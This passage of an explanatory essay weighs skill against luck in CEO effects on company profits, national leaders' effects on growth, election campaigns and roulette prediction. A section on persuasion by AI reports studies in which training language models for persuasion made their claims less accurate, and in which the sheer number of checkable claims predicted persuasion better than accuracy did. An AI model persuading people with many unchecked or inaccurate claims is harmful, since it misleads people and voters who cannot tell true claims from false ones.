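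Live trading removes the benefit of hindsight, but it takes years to distinguish skill from luck. The expected t-statistic of a record is the annual risk-adjusted return multiplied by the square root of the number of years. An excellent program, with a risk-adjusted return of 1.0, needs four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, and a program with a return of 0.5 on the same measure needs sixteen. In a three-month contest, the excellent program would finish behind the benchmark 31% of the time. If dozens of worthless programs entered the same contest, one would probably win.

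## How much chief executives and strategy explain in company profits

A fund manager's record contains a return for every month, but a chief executive (CEO) usually has only a handful of yearly profit figures from one company, and nobody can observe what that company would have earned under someone else. Researchers therefore compare hundreds of companies over long periods and estimate how much of the variance in profits is associated with who the CEO is. They call this share the CEO effect.

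### Splitting profits into components

Researchers usually measure profit by return on assets (ROA), a year's profit divided by the value of everything the company owns. In the standard method, they explain each ROA figure with a series of averages. They start with the average for all companies in that year, which captures booms and recessions. They then add how far the industry typically deviates from that average, how far the company typically deviates from its industry, and how far the company's ROA under each CEO typically deviates from the company's own average. At each step, they credit the new factor with the increase in the share of variance explained.

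The order of the steps matters because the factors overlap. Anyone who knows which CEO was in charge also knows the company and the industry. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, studied about 1,400 large American companies from 1993 to 2012. The CEO effect was 18.0% when they added CEOs last and 52.8% when they added them first. Adding CEOs first credits them with nearly everything that distinguishes their companies, including a famous brand or a profitable industry. Adding them last is more cautious, but if strong companies always hire strong CEOs, it credits the companies with the CEOs' skill.

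Lieberson and O'Connor began this line of research in 1972, and Weiner repeated their analysis in 1978 with later data. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) lists these studies and several others, including Crossland and Hambrick (2007). The two oldest studies measure profit as a percentage of sales, and the others use return on assets. Estimates of how much of the variation in profit CEOs explain range from 8.7% to 31.6%, and most lie between 10% and 20%. Hambrick and Quigley also applied three methods to their own data on 830 CEOs.

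| Study | Sample | Method | Year | Industry | Firm | CEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberson and O'Connor | 167 firms, 1946–1965 | Standard, CEO last | – | – | – | 14.5% |
| Weiner | 193 firms, 1956–1974 | Standard, CEO last | – | – | – | 8.7% |
| Crossland and Hambrick | 108 firms, 1988–2002 | All factors at once | 3.6% | 11.8% | 19.1% | 13.4% |
| Hambrick and Quigley | 315 firms, 1992–2011 | Standard, CEO last | 2.5% | 9.2% | 29.8% | 16.3% |
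| Hambrick and Quigley | Same | Multilevel model | 2.1% | 3.2% | 24.2% | 20.4% |
| Hambrick and Quigley | Same | Conditions at the CEO's start | 2.5% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 38.5% |

The last method more than doubles the CEO effect. Hambrick and Quigley devised it because the standard method compares each CEO with a company average that includes the CEO's own results. In their example, a company earns 4% for five years under one CEO, 8% for ten years under the next, and 4% for five years under a third. The company's average is 6%, so the second CEO gets credit for two percentage points, although profits rose by four when she took over. If the third CEO had kept profits at 8%, the average would be 7%, and the second CEO would get credit for only one point, even though her improvement had lasted. The standard method even rates Louis Gerstner, whom many people credit with saving IBM, as a poor CEO.

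Hambrick and Quigley instead compare each CEO's results with the conditions when the CEO took over. They measure those conditions by the company's return on assets in the two previous years and its stock-market value relative to its book value, compared with the rest of the industry. They also compare each year's result with the industry's profits that year, excluding the company's own.

This probably gives CEOs too much credit. Two years of earlier profits are a poor guide to a company's lasting strengths, and any strength not reflected in those profits or in the stock market counts as the new CEO's work. *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 33,996 yearly results, seven times as many as in the original. It attributes about a third of the variance to CEOs after correcting for the number of variables. The share tended to be smaller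 for larger companies and for CEOs with longer tenures.

The CEO effect also depends on how much freedom CEOs have. Lieberson and O'Connor found a much larger effect among makers of soap and toiletries than among shipbuilders, and Crossland and Hambrick found a much larger one in the United States than in Japan. Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?*, report that Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found an increase over 60 years of American data, from about 10% in the early decades to 20% in the last. Kleindienst and colleagues found that the CEO effect on accounting profits fell during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and then recovered, in both the United States and China. They suggest that CEOs have fewer options when money is short. Executives' skills are unlikely to have become more alike for a few years and then diverged again,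 so a change in the CEO effect need not mean a change in how much CEOs differ in ability.

### Firm effects and strategy

Under most methods, the firm effect in these studies is larger than the CEO effect. The firm effect measures how far companies' average profits differ from those of their industries over the whole period, whatever the cause. A good strategy, meaning good choices about what to sell, to whom and how, can produce such a difference, but so can an old patent, a protected local market or land bought cheaply decades ago. Accounting rules contribute too. A company with old factories can report a higher ROA than a rival with new ones, because accountants reduce the recorded value of a factory as it ages.

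The firm effect also misses much of what strategy does. If a company changes its strategy halfway through the period, its average combines results from both strategies. If the change came with a new CEO, the difference shows up as a CEO effect. When every rival copies a good strategy, it no longer raises one company's profits above the others'. The whole industry may then earn more, or competition may pass the gain on to customers and leave profits unchanged.

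Rumelt (1991) and McGahan and Porter (1997) separated the effect of the parent corporation from the effects of the individual businesses it owns. The business effects measure strategy more closely, since a conglomerate can compete well in one market and badly in another, but they also include every other lasting feature of each business. Neither study has a separate term for the CEO, so the other effects include the skill of long-serving executives.

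### How short tenures create a false effect

A CEO's average results over a few years reflect a good deal of luck, and the standard method counts that luck as part of the CEO effect. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a company earns 4% or 8% each year, and over eight years it earns 8, 8, 4, 8, 4, 8, 4 and 4. A CEO who served for the first four years would average 7%, and a successor who served for the last four would average 5%. The yearly results have a variance of 4 and the two averages have a variance of 1, so the CEOs appear to explain a quarter of the variance even though they had no influence.

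Shorter tenures make the false effect larger, even with the same eight results.

| Length of tenure | CEOs' average profits | False CEO effect |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 7%, 5% | 25% |
| Two years | 8%, 6%, 6%, 4% | 50% |
| One year | Same as the yearly results | 100% |

When each year's luck is independent of the others, the false effect has a simple expected value:

false CEO effect = (number of CEOs − number of companies) / (number of yearly results − 1)

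For two CEOs at one company over eight years, the average false effect is 1/7, or 14%. The effect in the example was larger because the coin happened to favour the first CEO.

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, applied the standard method to American companies and found a CEO effect of 17.7% of the variance in return on assets (ROA). He then kept the same years, industries, companies and CEOs but replaced every ROA figure with a random number from a bell curve. CEOs could not have influenced these numbers, but the method still produced an average CEO effect of 13.3% over 100 trials. Fitza subtracted this false effect from the original estimate and concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variance could clearly be due to CEOs.

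Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with nearly the same companies but left out CEOs who had served for only one year, because the method fits a single year's result perfectly. With random numbers they found a CEO effect of 11.0%. Their data contain 20,348 yearly results, 1,399 companies and 3,627 CEOs, so the formula gives (3,627 − 1,399)/(20,348 − 1), which is also 11.0%. When they put the one-year CEOs back, the false effect rose to about 13%, close to Fitza's figure.

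They then used two methods that allow for chance. The first, adjusted R-squared, lowers the explained share according to how many averages the method uses. The second, a multilevel model, assumes that the true effects of CEOs follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width, rather than giving every CEO a separate average. The estimated width should stay close to zero unless CEOs' averages differ by more than yearly luck would produce, so the method resembles subtracting a chance benchmark in baseball.

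| Method | CEO effect, real profits | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, CEO last | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Adjusted R-squared | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza's subtraction removes too much. His random data are all noise, but years, industries and companies explain a good part of the variation in real profits, so the CEO averages pick up less noise. In Quigley and Graffin's data, the standard method leaves 44% of the variance in real profits unexplained, compared with 82% for pure noise. Noise therefore makes up roughly 44/82, or 54%, of the variance in real profits. The false effect should shrink in proportion, from 11% to about 6%, which leaves a CEO effect of around 12%. The same rough correction to Fitza's figures leaves about 11%, more than twice his estimate. With Hambrick and Quigley's method, which is based on starting conditions, the correction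 lowers the CEO effect from 38.5% to about 30%, close to what Keller and colleagues found in the larger sample.

In the multilevel model, the CEO effect has a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points of ROA, and the average company in the sample has an ROA of 4.6%. If the whole effect were skill, a CEO one standard deviation above the average would raise a typical company's ROA to more than 8%, which would matter a great deal to shareholders.

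### Luck that lasts for years

Fitza's random numbers were independent from one year to the next, but luck in business often lasts longer than a year. Quigley and Graffin acknowledge that a new CEO may benefit from a product that a predecessor developed. They also cite Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of cars with faulty ignition switches when she became head of General Motors. Their models correct for luck that changes every year but cannot separate a CEO's skill from good luck that coincides with the CEO's tenure.

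Quigley and Graffin reply that such events should cancel out across many CEOs, because luck can hide a distinctive performance as easily as it can create one. Luck does cancel out in the average, but it still increases the variance of results, as it does in a league table.

Luck that persists from year to year can account for a large part of a company's average profit under a CEO. If luck is independent from year to year, the variance of its four-year average is 25% of its single-year variance. If each year's luck has a correlation of 0.7 with the next year's, the variance of the average is 68% of the single-year variance. A multilevel model that treats yearly luck as independent would count much of this persistent luck as a CEO effect.

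In his reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), Fitza claims that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method one uses. The strength of this claim depends on how long luck lasts in real companies, which is hard to measure separately from the effects of management. Fitza had already shown that the standard method inflates the CEO effect, and Quigley and Graffin showed that luck varying independently each year cannot explain all of it. But a multilevel estimate of 21.8% measures how much profits differ between CEOs' tenures, whatever the cause, so it is better read as an upper limit on the effect of skill in that sample than as an estimate of it.

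Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, tested whether information about the CEO helps predict a company's profits. They trained models on some of the data for 1,245 companies and 1,779 CEOs and tested them on the rest. Information about the CEO added little accuracy to predictions based on the company alone, and nearly 100 other models and specifications gave similar results.

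This is hard to reconcile with the larger estimates. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, yearly luck has a standard deviation of 5.7 points of ROA, so a four-year average is off by about 2.8 points. CEOs differ by 3.7 points in the same model, which should be large enough for the average to help predict the next year. One possible explanation is that the company data already reflected part of what the CEO had done. Another is that much of the measured CEO effect is luck that does not continue.

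*CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025), a preprint covering all Hungarian companies from 1992 to 2022, compares real changes of CEO with invented ones at random dates in companies that kept the same leadership. Any apparent improvement or decline after an invented change must come from luck or the company's circumstances, so the invented changes directly measure how much of the apparent CEO effect is false. After this correction, a CEO who was better than the previous one raised the company's performance by 3%, and a worse one lowered it by 2%.

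The preprint measures productivity, so its figures are not directly comparable with shares of variance in ROA. A 3% productivity gain can raise profit by much more than 3%. If a company with sales of 100 and costs of 90 produces and sells 3% more from the same inputs, its profit rises from 10 to 13. The preprint also attributes 30% of the growth in productivity differences during companies' first ten years to changes of CEO. The data include many small companies, where one person can presumably influence most of what happens.

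### Managers who change companies

If a manager gets similar results at two companies, the first company's brand and customers cannot explain the similarity. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed top managers who moved between large companies and estimated an effect for each person. They found that individual managers account for a significant part of the differences in how companies invest, borrow and organise themselves. Managers also differed in their effects on performance, and those with better results earned more and were more likely to work for well-governed companies. Hambrick and Quigley add that managers' estimated effects on return on assets were correlated from one job to the next.

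Hambrick and Quigley cite Mackey's analysis of 51 companies whose CEOs had led more than one firm. The CEO effect was 29.2%, well above most estimates for CEOs in general, and Mackey concluded that these CEOs and the companies that hire them are distinctive. Boards also choose managers for a purpose. A board that has already decided to cut costs may hire someone known for cutting them, so the manager's "style" follows from the board's plan.

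*Revisiting managerial “style”* (2023) reports a replication in which the effects were generally weaker than in the original study. The researchers then shuffled the managers' periods at their companies, much as Berry and Fowler do with political leaders in their permutation test, and found effects about as strong as in the real data. This result is a serious objection to the evidence on managers' styles of borrowing and spending, but it is less relevant to profits.

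Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, compared CEO departures that boards chose with those caused by outside events such as death. Company policies changed by unusually large amounts only after the departures that boards chose. Fee and colleagues conclude that managers do not carry a style from one employer to another. They still think CEOs may affect policy, because the changes were larger when boards probably had more candidates to choose from. On this view, boards that want a change of direction choose a CEO suited to it, so individual managers matter less when the board does not want change.

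### Hospital stays and sudden deaths

A CEO's illness comes closer to an experiment, since it usually has little to do with the company's prospects. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used Danish records to study what happened to companies while their CEOs were in hospital. Profitability and investment fell, and financial distress became more likely, according to the summary in *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026).

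This is good evidence that companies need their CEOs' attention, but it isn't evidence that some CEOs are better than others, because a company would suffer from its CEO's absence even if all CEOs were equally skilled.

A chief executive's death is informative about differences in skill because another person takes over the job, but earlier studies of these deaths conflict. Bennedsen and colleagues found in 2010 that profitability, investment and growth declined after CEO deaths at Danish companies, most of them private. Fee and colleagues studied 109 deaths at listed American companies and found no unusual changes.

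Jenter and colleagues collected 449 deaths of CEOs at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 152 were sudden, such as deaths in car accidents. Share prices fell by an average of 1.0% over the four days around a sudden death, which was not statistically significant. But a tenth of the companies lost at least 13% of their value, and another tenth gained at least 11%.

Share prices always fluctuate, so some of those extremes would have occurred anyway. The extra movement compared with normal days is a better measure, and it averaged 3.6% in either direction. The direction depended partly on who had died.

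| Group | Average share price change over four days |
|---|---|
| CEOs under 59 | −3.4% |
| CEOs over 65 | +4.4% |
| Younger founders | −5.9% |
| Older founders | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |

The gains are the most revealing part of this evidence, because disruption alone could explain why one company loses value when its CEO dies but not why another gains 11%. Shareholders apparently expected the successor to be better or lower-paid, and Jenter and colleagues find that pay differences are usually too small to explain much.

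Investors can be wrong, so Jenter and colleagues also looked at later results. Average profitability barely changed after chief executives died suddenly, as Fee and colleagues had found, but the changes varied unusually widely between companies. Profitability tended to fall where the share price had dropped most and rise where it had risen most. Over the next three years, companies in the bottom third by share price reaction failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and those in the top third failed 5.7 points less often. With about 50 companies in each third, each gap amounts to only a few failures, so the evidence from profitability is probably more reliable.

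These comparisons measure the difference between a CEO and the successor, not the full value of either. If a brilliant CEO died and an equally brilliant one took over, the company's performance would change little. The effect of a death therefore depends on how easily the company can find a similar person. Jenter and colleagues cite a study of Italian companies in which executives' deaths damaged performance only where the local labour market offered few replacements. They also cite Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), who found that share prices, dividends and ROA fell at companies in Nazi Germany that had forced out their Jewish executives.

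A randomised trial leaves less doubt about cause and effect. In a trial in India, published in 2013, Bloom and colleagues assigned management consulting to companies at random. Such a trial tests management practices, not individual executives, and measures the return to better management. It does not show how much of the variance in profits management explains, because that depends on how much practices differ among companies that received no help.

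### How long success must last

Companies can stay profitable for many years without unusually good management, so long success is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed address this problem in *How Long Must a Firm Be Great to Rule Out Chance?* (2012). The answer depends on how much one year's profits carry over to the next.

Suppose that 1,000 companies are equally well run and that chance decides which of them are in the most profitable fifth each year. If each year is independent, a given company has about a one in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of being in the top fifth for five particular years in a row, so probably none of the companies would do it. Now suppose that a company in the top fifth has a 60% chance of staying there for another year, because its contracts, patents and loyal customers do not disappear at once.

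| Years in a row in the top fifth | Expected companies, independent years | Expected companies, 60% chance of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 8 | 72 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 2 |

Even ten excellent years in a row would not rule out chance in this example. A writer who studied the 26 companies with five good years to learn why they succeeded would find plenty of confident executives with plausible explanations, but those companies would be no better managed than the other 974. Comparing them with companies that made similar choices and failed would be more useful than studying them alone.

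The calculation treats the carry-over as luck, but some of it may come from skill. A CEO who builds a strong brand deserves credit for the profits it later brings in, including those earned after the CEO leaves. Profit figures alone cannot show whether a company inherited its advantage, found it by chance or built it through good decisions.

### The people who become chief executives

Restriction of range makes the CEO effect smaller than it would be if companies appointed people at random, so a CEO effect of 12% does not mean that an untrained person could run a large company nearly as well as its current CEO. The Swedish test scores collected by Adams and colleagues suggest that boards do not choose mainly on cognitive ability. Experience, ambition, social skills and family connections presumably matter too.

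It is also unclear which qualities make some CEOs better for profits than others. In the study of CEOs' sudden deaths, the measured characteristics of the CEOs and their companies together explained only a small part of the share price reactions. Shareholders seem to have judged the CEOs mostly on other information, and their judgements predicted later profits better than age, tenure or company size did.

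## How much political leaders and campaigns change outcomes

Skill may matter more in winning office than in governing, or the reverse. A skilled campaigner can govern badly, and a capable president can lose office because of a recession that began abroad. Voters, like shareholders, have trouble judging a leader's skill because nobody can observe how the country would have done under someone else.

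### What decides who wins

The state of the economy predicts elections only loosely. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) reports that economic growth accounts for 23% of the variance in the incumbent party's share of the vote in American presidential elections over the period studied. The other 77% includes the effects of wars, scandals, the candidates and the quality of their campaigns.

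The growth rate leaves 77% of the variance in the incumbent party's vote share unexplained, so knowing it reduces the typical forecast error by only 12% (the square root of 0.77 is 0.88). If the vote share has a standard deviation of 5 points, a forecast based on growth alone will typically miss by 4.4 points. In a two-party race, a miss of that size changes the margin by almost nine points, more than the popular-vote margin in any presidential election this century. Most voters support the same party every time, which makes results easier to predict but leaves few votes for a campaign to win.

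Campaigns seem to have great trouble persuading voters. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They also ran nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

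Campaigns can still differ in skill when their average effect is zero. In a brief on this research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, experience and intuition. At that rate, 10,000 extra votes would take nearly 180,000 conversations.

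### Campaigns that cancel out

Campaigns can have large effects that never show up in election results, because opposing campaigns offset each other. Suppose that a competent campaign gains 4 points against an opponent who does not campaign, and that campaigns differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. When two such campaigns compete, most of their gains cancel, and the remaining difference has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If vote shares have a standard deviation of 5 points, campaign skill accounts for 2% of the variance, even though a candidate who stopped campaigning would lose 4 points.

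Field experiments avoid part of this problem by comparing voters in the same race who did and did not get a visit. But they measure the effect of one more visit when both sides have already sent voters a great many messages. Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect is good evidence that an ordinary campaign gains little from extra canvassing in a general election, but we can't infer much from it about a campaign whose methods are far better than its opponent's.

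### When a leader dies in office

Comparing a country's growth under successive leaders is misleading because a bad economy can bring down a government, and the new leader then gets credit for the recovery. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 suitable deaths in data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries after 1945.

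For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they needed to know how much change to expect by chance. If yearly growth has a variance of σ² and leaders make no difference, the change between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5. They squared each actual change, divided it by this expected variance and averaged the results. The average should be close to 1 if leaders don't matter, and it was 1.31.

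The size of the leaders' effect follows from the extra 0.31. Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the variance due to leaders is 0.312 × 6² / 5, or 2.25, and its square root is 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The calculation assumes that each leader's quality is unrelated to the previous leader's. If good leaders tend to follow good ones, the true effect is larger.

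Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards, and in Mozambique it went from −7.7% under Samora Machel to 2.4%. These are among the most dramatic cases, and in many others growth hardly changed. The average change across all 57 leaders' deaths was almost exactly zero, so the deaths did not simply disrupt the economy. But growth rose more than usual after some deaths and fell more than usual after others, as profits did when chief executives died suddenly. When Jones and Olken moved the dates of death back by five or six years as a check, the unusual changes disappeared.

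The effect came from autocrats, among whom a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality corresponded to a 2.1-point difference in annual growth. It was stronger among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Democratic institutions may limit what any leader can do, or elections may produce leaders of similar quality, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

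### How little growth reveals about a leader

Even if leaders affect growth, a country's growth rate is a very poor guide to how good its leader is. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate the contribution of every national leader since 1950. After removing regional and global trends, their model divides a country's yearly growth into a leader effect, a lasting country effect and luck. The standard deviations are roughly 1.5 percentage points for leaders, 1 point for countries and 5 points for a single year's luck.

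Luck partly averages out over a leader's time in office, but most leaders do not serve long enough. Over six years, about the average tenure in the data, luck still has a standard deviation of 5/√6, or 2 points, which is more than the difference between leaders. With a longer tenure, if one person has ruled for most of a country's recorded history, it is hard to tell the leader's effect from the country's.

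Easterly and Pennings simulated growth under leaders whose true quality they had set, and compared three ways of estimating that quality. Average growth during the leader's tenure was off by 3.2 points, while assuming that all leaders are equally good was off by only 1.5. The best method was off by 1.3 points. It compares the leader's record with growth under the country's other leaders, then shrinks the difference heavily towards zero, much as Tango does with a baseball team's record. Voters do respond to growth, so elections partly reward luck, and a voter who judges leaders by average growth would do worse than one who ignores growth.

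With the best method, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish the effect on growth from zero for only about 45 of 650 leaders. Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, whom many people already admired, had the highest estimate. Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general whose coup in Haiti led to crippling foreign sanctions, had the clearest negative effect. As his case shows, a "leader effect" includes everything that follows from a person's rule, not just economic management. The list often changes when Easterly and Pennings use other sources of growth data.

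Autocrats do not dominate the list, although Easterly and Pennings agree that they vary more in quality than democratic leaders do. Growth in autocracies is so erratic that a good autocrat is no easier to identify than a good democrat. Foreign donors who support a repressive ruler because the economy is growing may well be rewarding luck.

### Shuffling the leaders

Deaths in office are rare, so Berry and Fowler designed a test that uses every change of leader. Unlike many studies of chief executives, it allows for luck that lasts for years. The test has four steps:

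1. Calculate how much of the variance in an outcome, such as yearly growth, the averages under each leader explain.
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, keeping the length of each term the same.
3. Calculate the explained variance again for the shuffled terms.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times and count how often the shuffled terms explain more than the real ones.

Suppose a country grows by 6%, 6% and 2% in three successive years, with leader A in office for the first two and leader B for the third. Their average growth rates, 6% and 2%, explain all of the variance in growth. If B had served the first year and A the last two, their averages would be 6% and 4%, which explain only 25%. One country with two possible orders is too little evidence for a conclusion, but if the real terms fit the data better than shuffled ones across many countries, growth probably changes when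 leaders do.

Shuffling whole terms keeps long booms and slumps in the data. These booms and slumps inflate the explained variance equally in the real and shuffled versions, so they cancel out of the comparison. The method needs terms of different lengths, because swapping two leaders who each served two years leaves the averages unchanged.

| Leaders | Outcome | Variance explained, real terms | Average of shuffled terms | Shuffles that explain more than the real terms |
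|---|---|---|---|---|
| All national leaders | Economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Leaders in lasting autocracies | Economic growth | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Leaders in lasting democracies | Economic growth | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% |
| US governors | Income | 16.6% | 15.4% | 23.9% |
| US governors | Property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| US mayors | Employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 42.9% |
| Chief executives | Return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41.1% |
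| NFL coaches | Wins | 35.0% | 31.8% | 1.5% |
| NBA coaches | Wins | 41.5% | 31.5% | under 0.1% |

Differences between mayors appear to explain 61% of the variance in employment, but invented terms of office explain just as much, which is why real terms need to be compared with shuffled ones. Governors also had no detectable effect on income or employment. They did affect state revenue and property crime, but their party did not account for those differences.

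Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders explain 24% of the variation in growth within countries, which is probably too high as a share of variance. They got the figure by adding leader effects of known size to simulated data. As they describe it, they counted leader effects one ninth as large as the random noise as a tenth of the variation. But variance depends on squares, so effects of that size make up only about 1% of it. If the simulations worked as described, the corrected figure for national leaders is about 9%. That is close to the result from deaths in office, where leader effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points out of 6, or 6% of the variance. The same correction puts coaches at about 7% of the variance in NFL teams' wins from season to season, and at 15% or more in the NBA.

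For companies, only one of nine outcomes, the amount of cash held, gave a statistically significant result, and one such result in nine tests could easily be luck. This conflicts with most estimates of the CEO effect, perhaps partly because Berry and Fowler generally measured outcomes as growth from the year before. If they did this for profits too, an executive who raised profits once and kept them at the new level would show almost no effect after the first year.

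Like other comparisons within a selected group, the test would also find nothing if voters or boards always chose equally good people.

Berry and Fowler also used football to test how long a leader needs to prove skill. They simulated 10,000 leagues in which all coaches were equally good, and a coach matched Bill Belichick's record over 17 seasons with the New England Patriots in only five of them, so his success was almost certainly not just luck. But no coach in NFL history passed this test after four seasons, and the quickest took five. A president who serves a single four-year term has even less chance to prove skill, because economic growth depends on much more than the president.

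### Persuasion by AI

Conversational AI could give one side in a campaign a large advantage, which is rare in contests between similar human teams. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Both probably matter more than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual. The same methods made the models' claims less accurate.

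Unlike that study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers assigned the partners at random and did not tell participants which kind they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows the shift in agreement compared with people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

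| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI led the debaters by 6.0 points in a comparison limited to the first experiment, and led the coached debaters by 4.1 points in the second. But the debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance.

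Human persuaders differed very little from one another, with a standard deviation between individuals of about 0.7 points within the groups. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. As in chess, the range of skill among people gave little idea of how much better a persuader could be.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across the different groups of humans and AIs, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell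 true claims from false ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

### From a study to votes

Most of the shift in attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

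Reaching voters is harder outside a study. The participants had volunteered and were paid, whereas a campaign has to interest people who would rather do something else. If a campaign got 5% of voters to have one conversation each with the AI the day before the election, average agreement among all voters would rise by about 0.6 points. If those conversations happened five to ten months earlier, only 0.1 points would remain on election day.

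Almost half of the people who opposed a proposal before talking to the AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans. Yet someone can change their mind about one policy and still vote for the same party. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI did shift voters' preferences, but a preference stated in a study can also fade before election day.

AI could still matter in a close race because it would let a campaign talk to more voters than its canvassers could reach. At Working America's rate of gain, winning 10,000 votes would take 180,000 conversations. That would require many canvassers, but a program could do it cheaply if enough voters were willing to talk to it. The opposing campaign could do the same, and if both sides used equally persuasive systems, most of the gains would cancel. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies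 that build the systems could still influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

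## Whether luck depends on who is predicting

Studies of companies and governments treat whatever their models cannot explain as luck, but an observer with better information might have predicted some of it. On the same roulette spin, for example, a player who times the ball with a hidden computer can do better than one who guesses and depends entirely on chance.

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and better information or analysis can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty would remain even with all obtainable knowledge. The line between them moves when instruments and computers improve, or when a rule bans an instrument such as a camera. An estimate of irreducible error, the error that would remain for any predictor with the information obtainable beforehand, therefore has to specify what information is obtainable.

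### Roulette, coins and cards

A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on one pocket pays 35 to 1, so a random bet loses 2.7% on average. Casinos traditionally accept bets while the ball is moving, which gives players time to measure its speed. In the early twentieth century, the mathematician Henri Poincaré used a similar wheel to show that a tiny difference in the first push can change the result. He assumed that nobody could measure the push accurately enough to predict the result.

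Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later built a wearable computer for this purpose. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, report Thorp's claim that he could expect to gain 15% on slightly tilted wheels, and 44% with the computer. A tilt of 0.2 degrees was enough, because the ball then rarely drops from one part of the track. About a third of the Las Vegas wheels that Thorp studied were tilted this much. To gain 44% by betting on single pockets, a player must pick the right one 4% of the time instead of 2.7%, so even a very profitable method can leave most of the uncertainty.

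Small and Tse tried to predict a level wheel. The ball circles the outer track, slowed by friction, until it reaches a fixed speed at which it can no longer stay up on the slope:

time left on the track = (current speed − speed at which the ball drops) / rate of slowing

Suppose the ball makes 2 turns a second, slows by 0.1 turns a second every second, and drops at 1 turn a second. It drops after 10 seconds and 15 turns. If the player's estimate of the rate of slowing is off by 1%, the predicted position is off by about 0.15 of a turn, or five to six pockets. An estimate with half that error would put the predicted position off by about half as much. After the ball drops, it hits metal deflectors and bounces between pockets, and Small and Tse treat this last phase as random.

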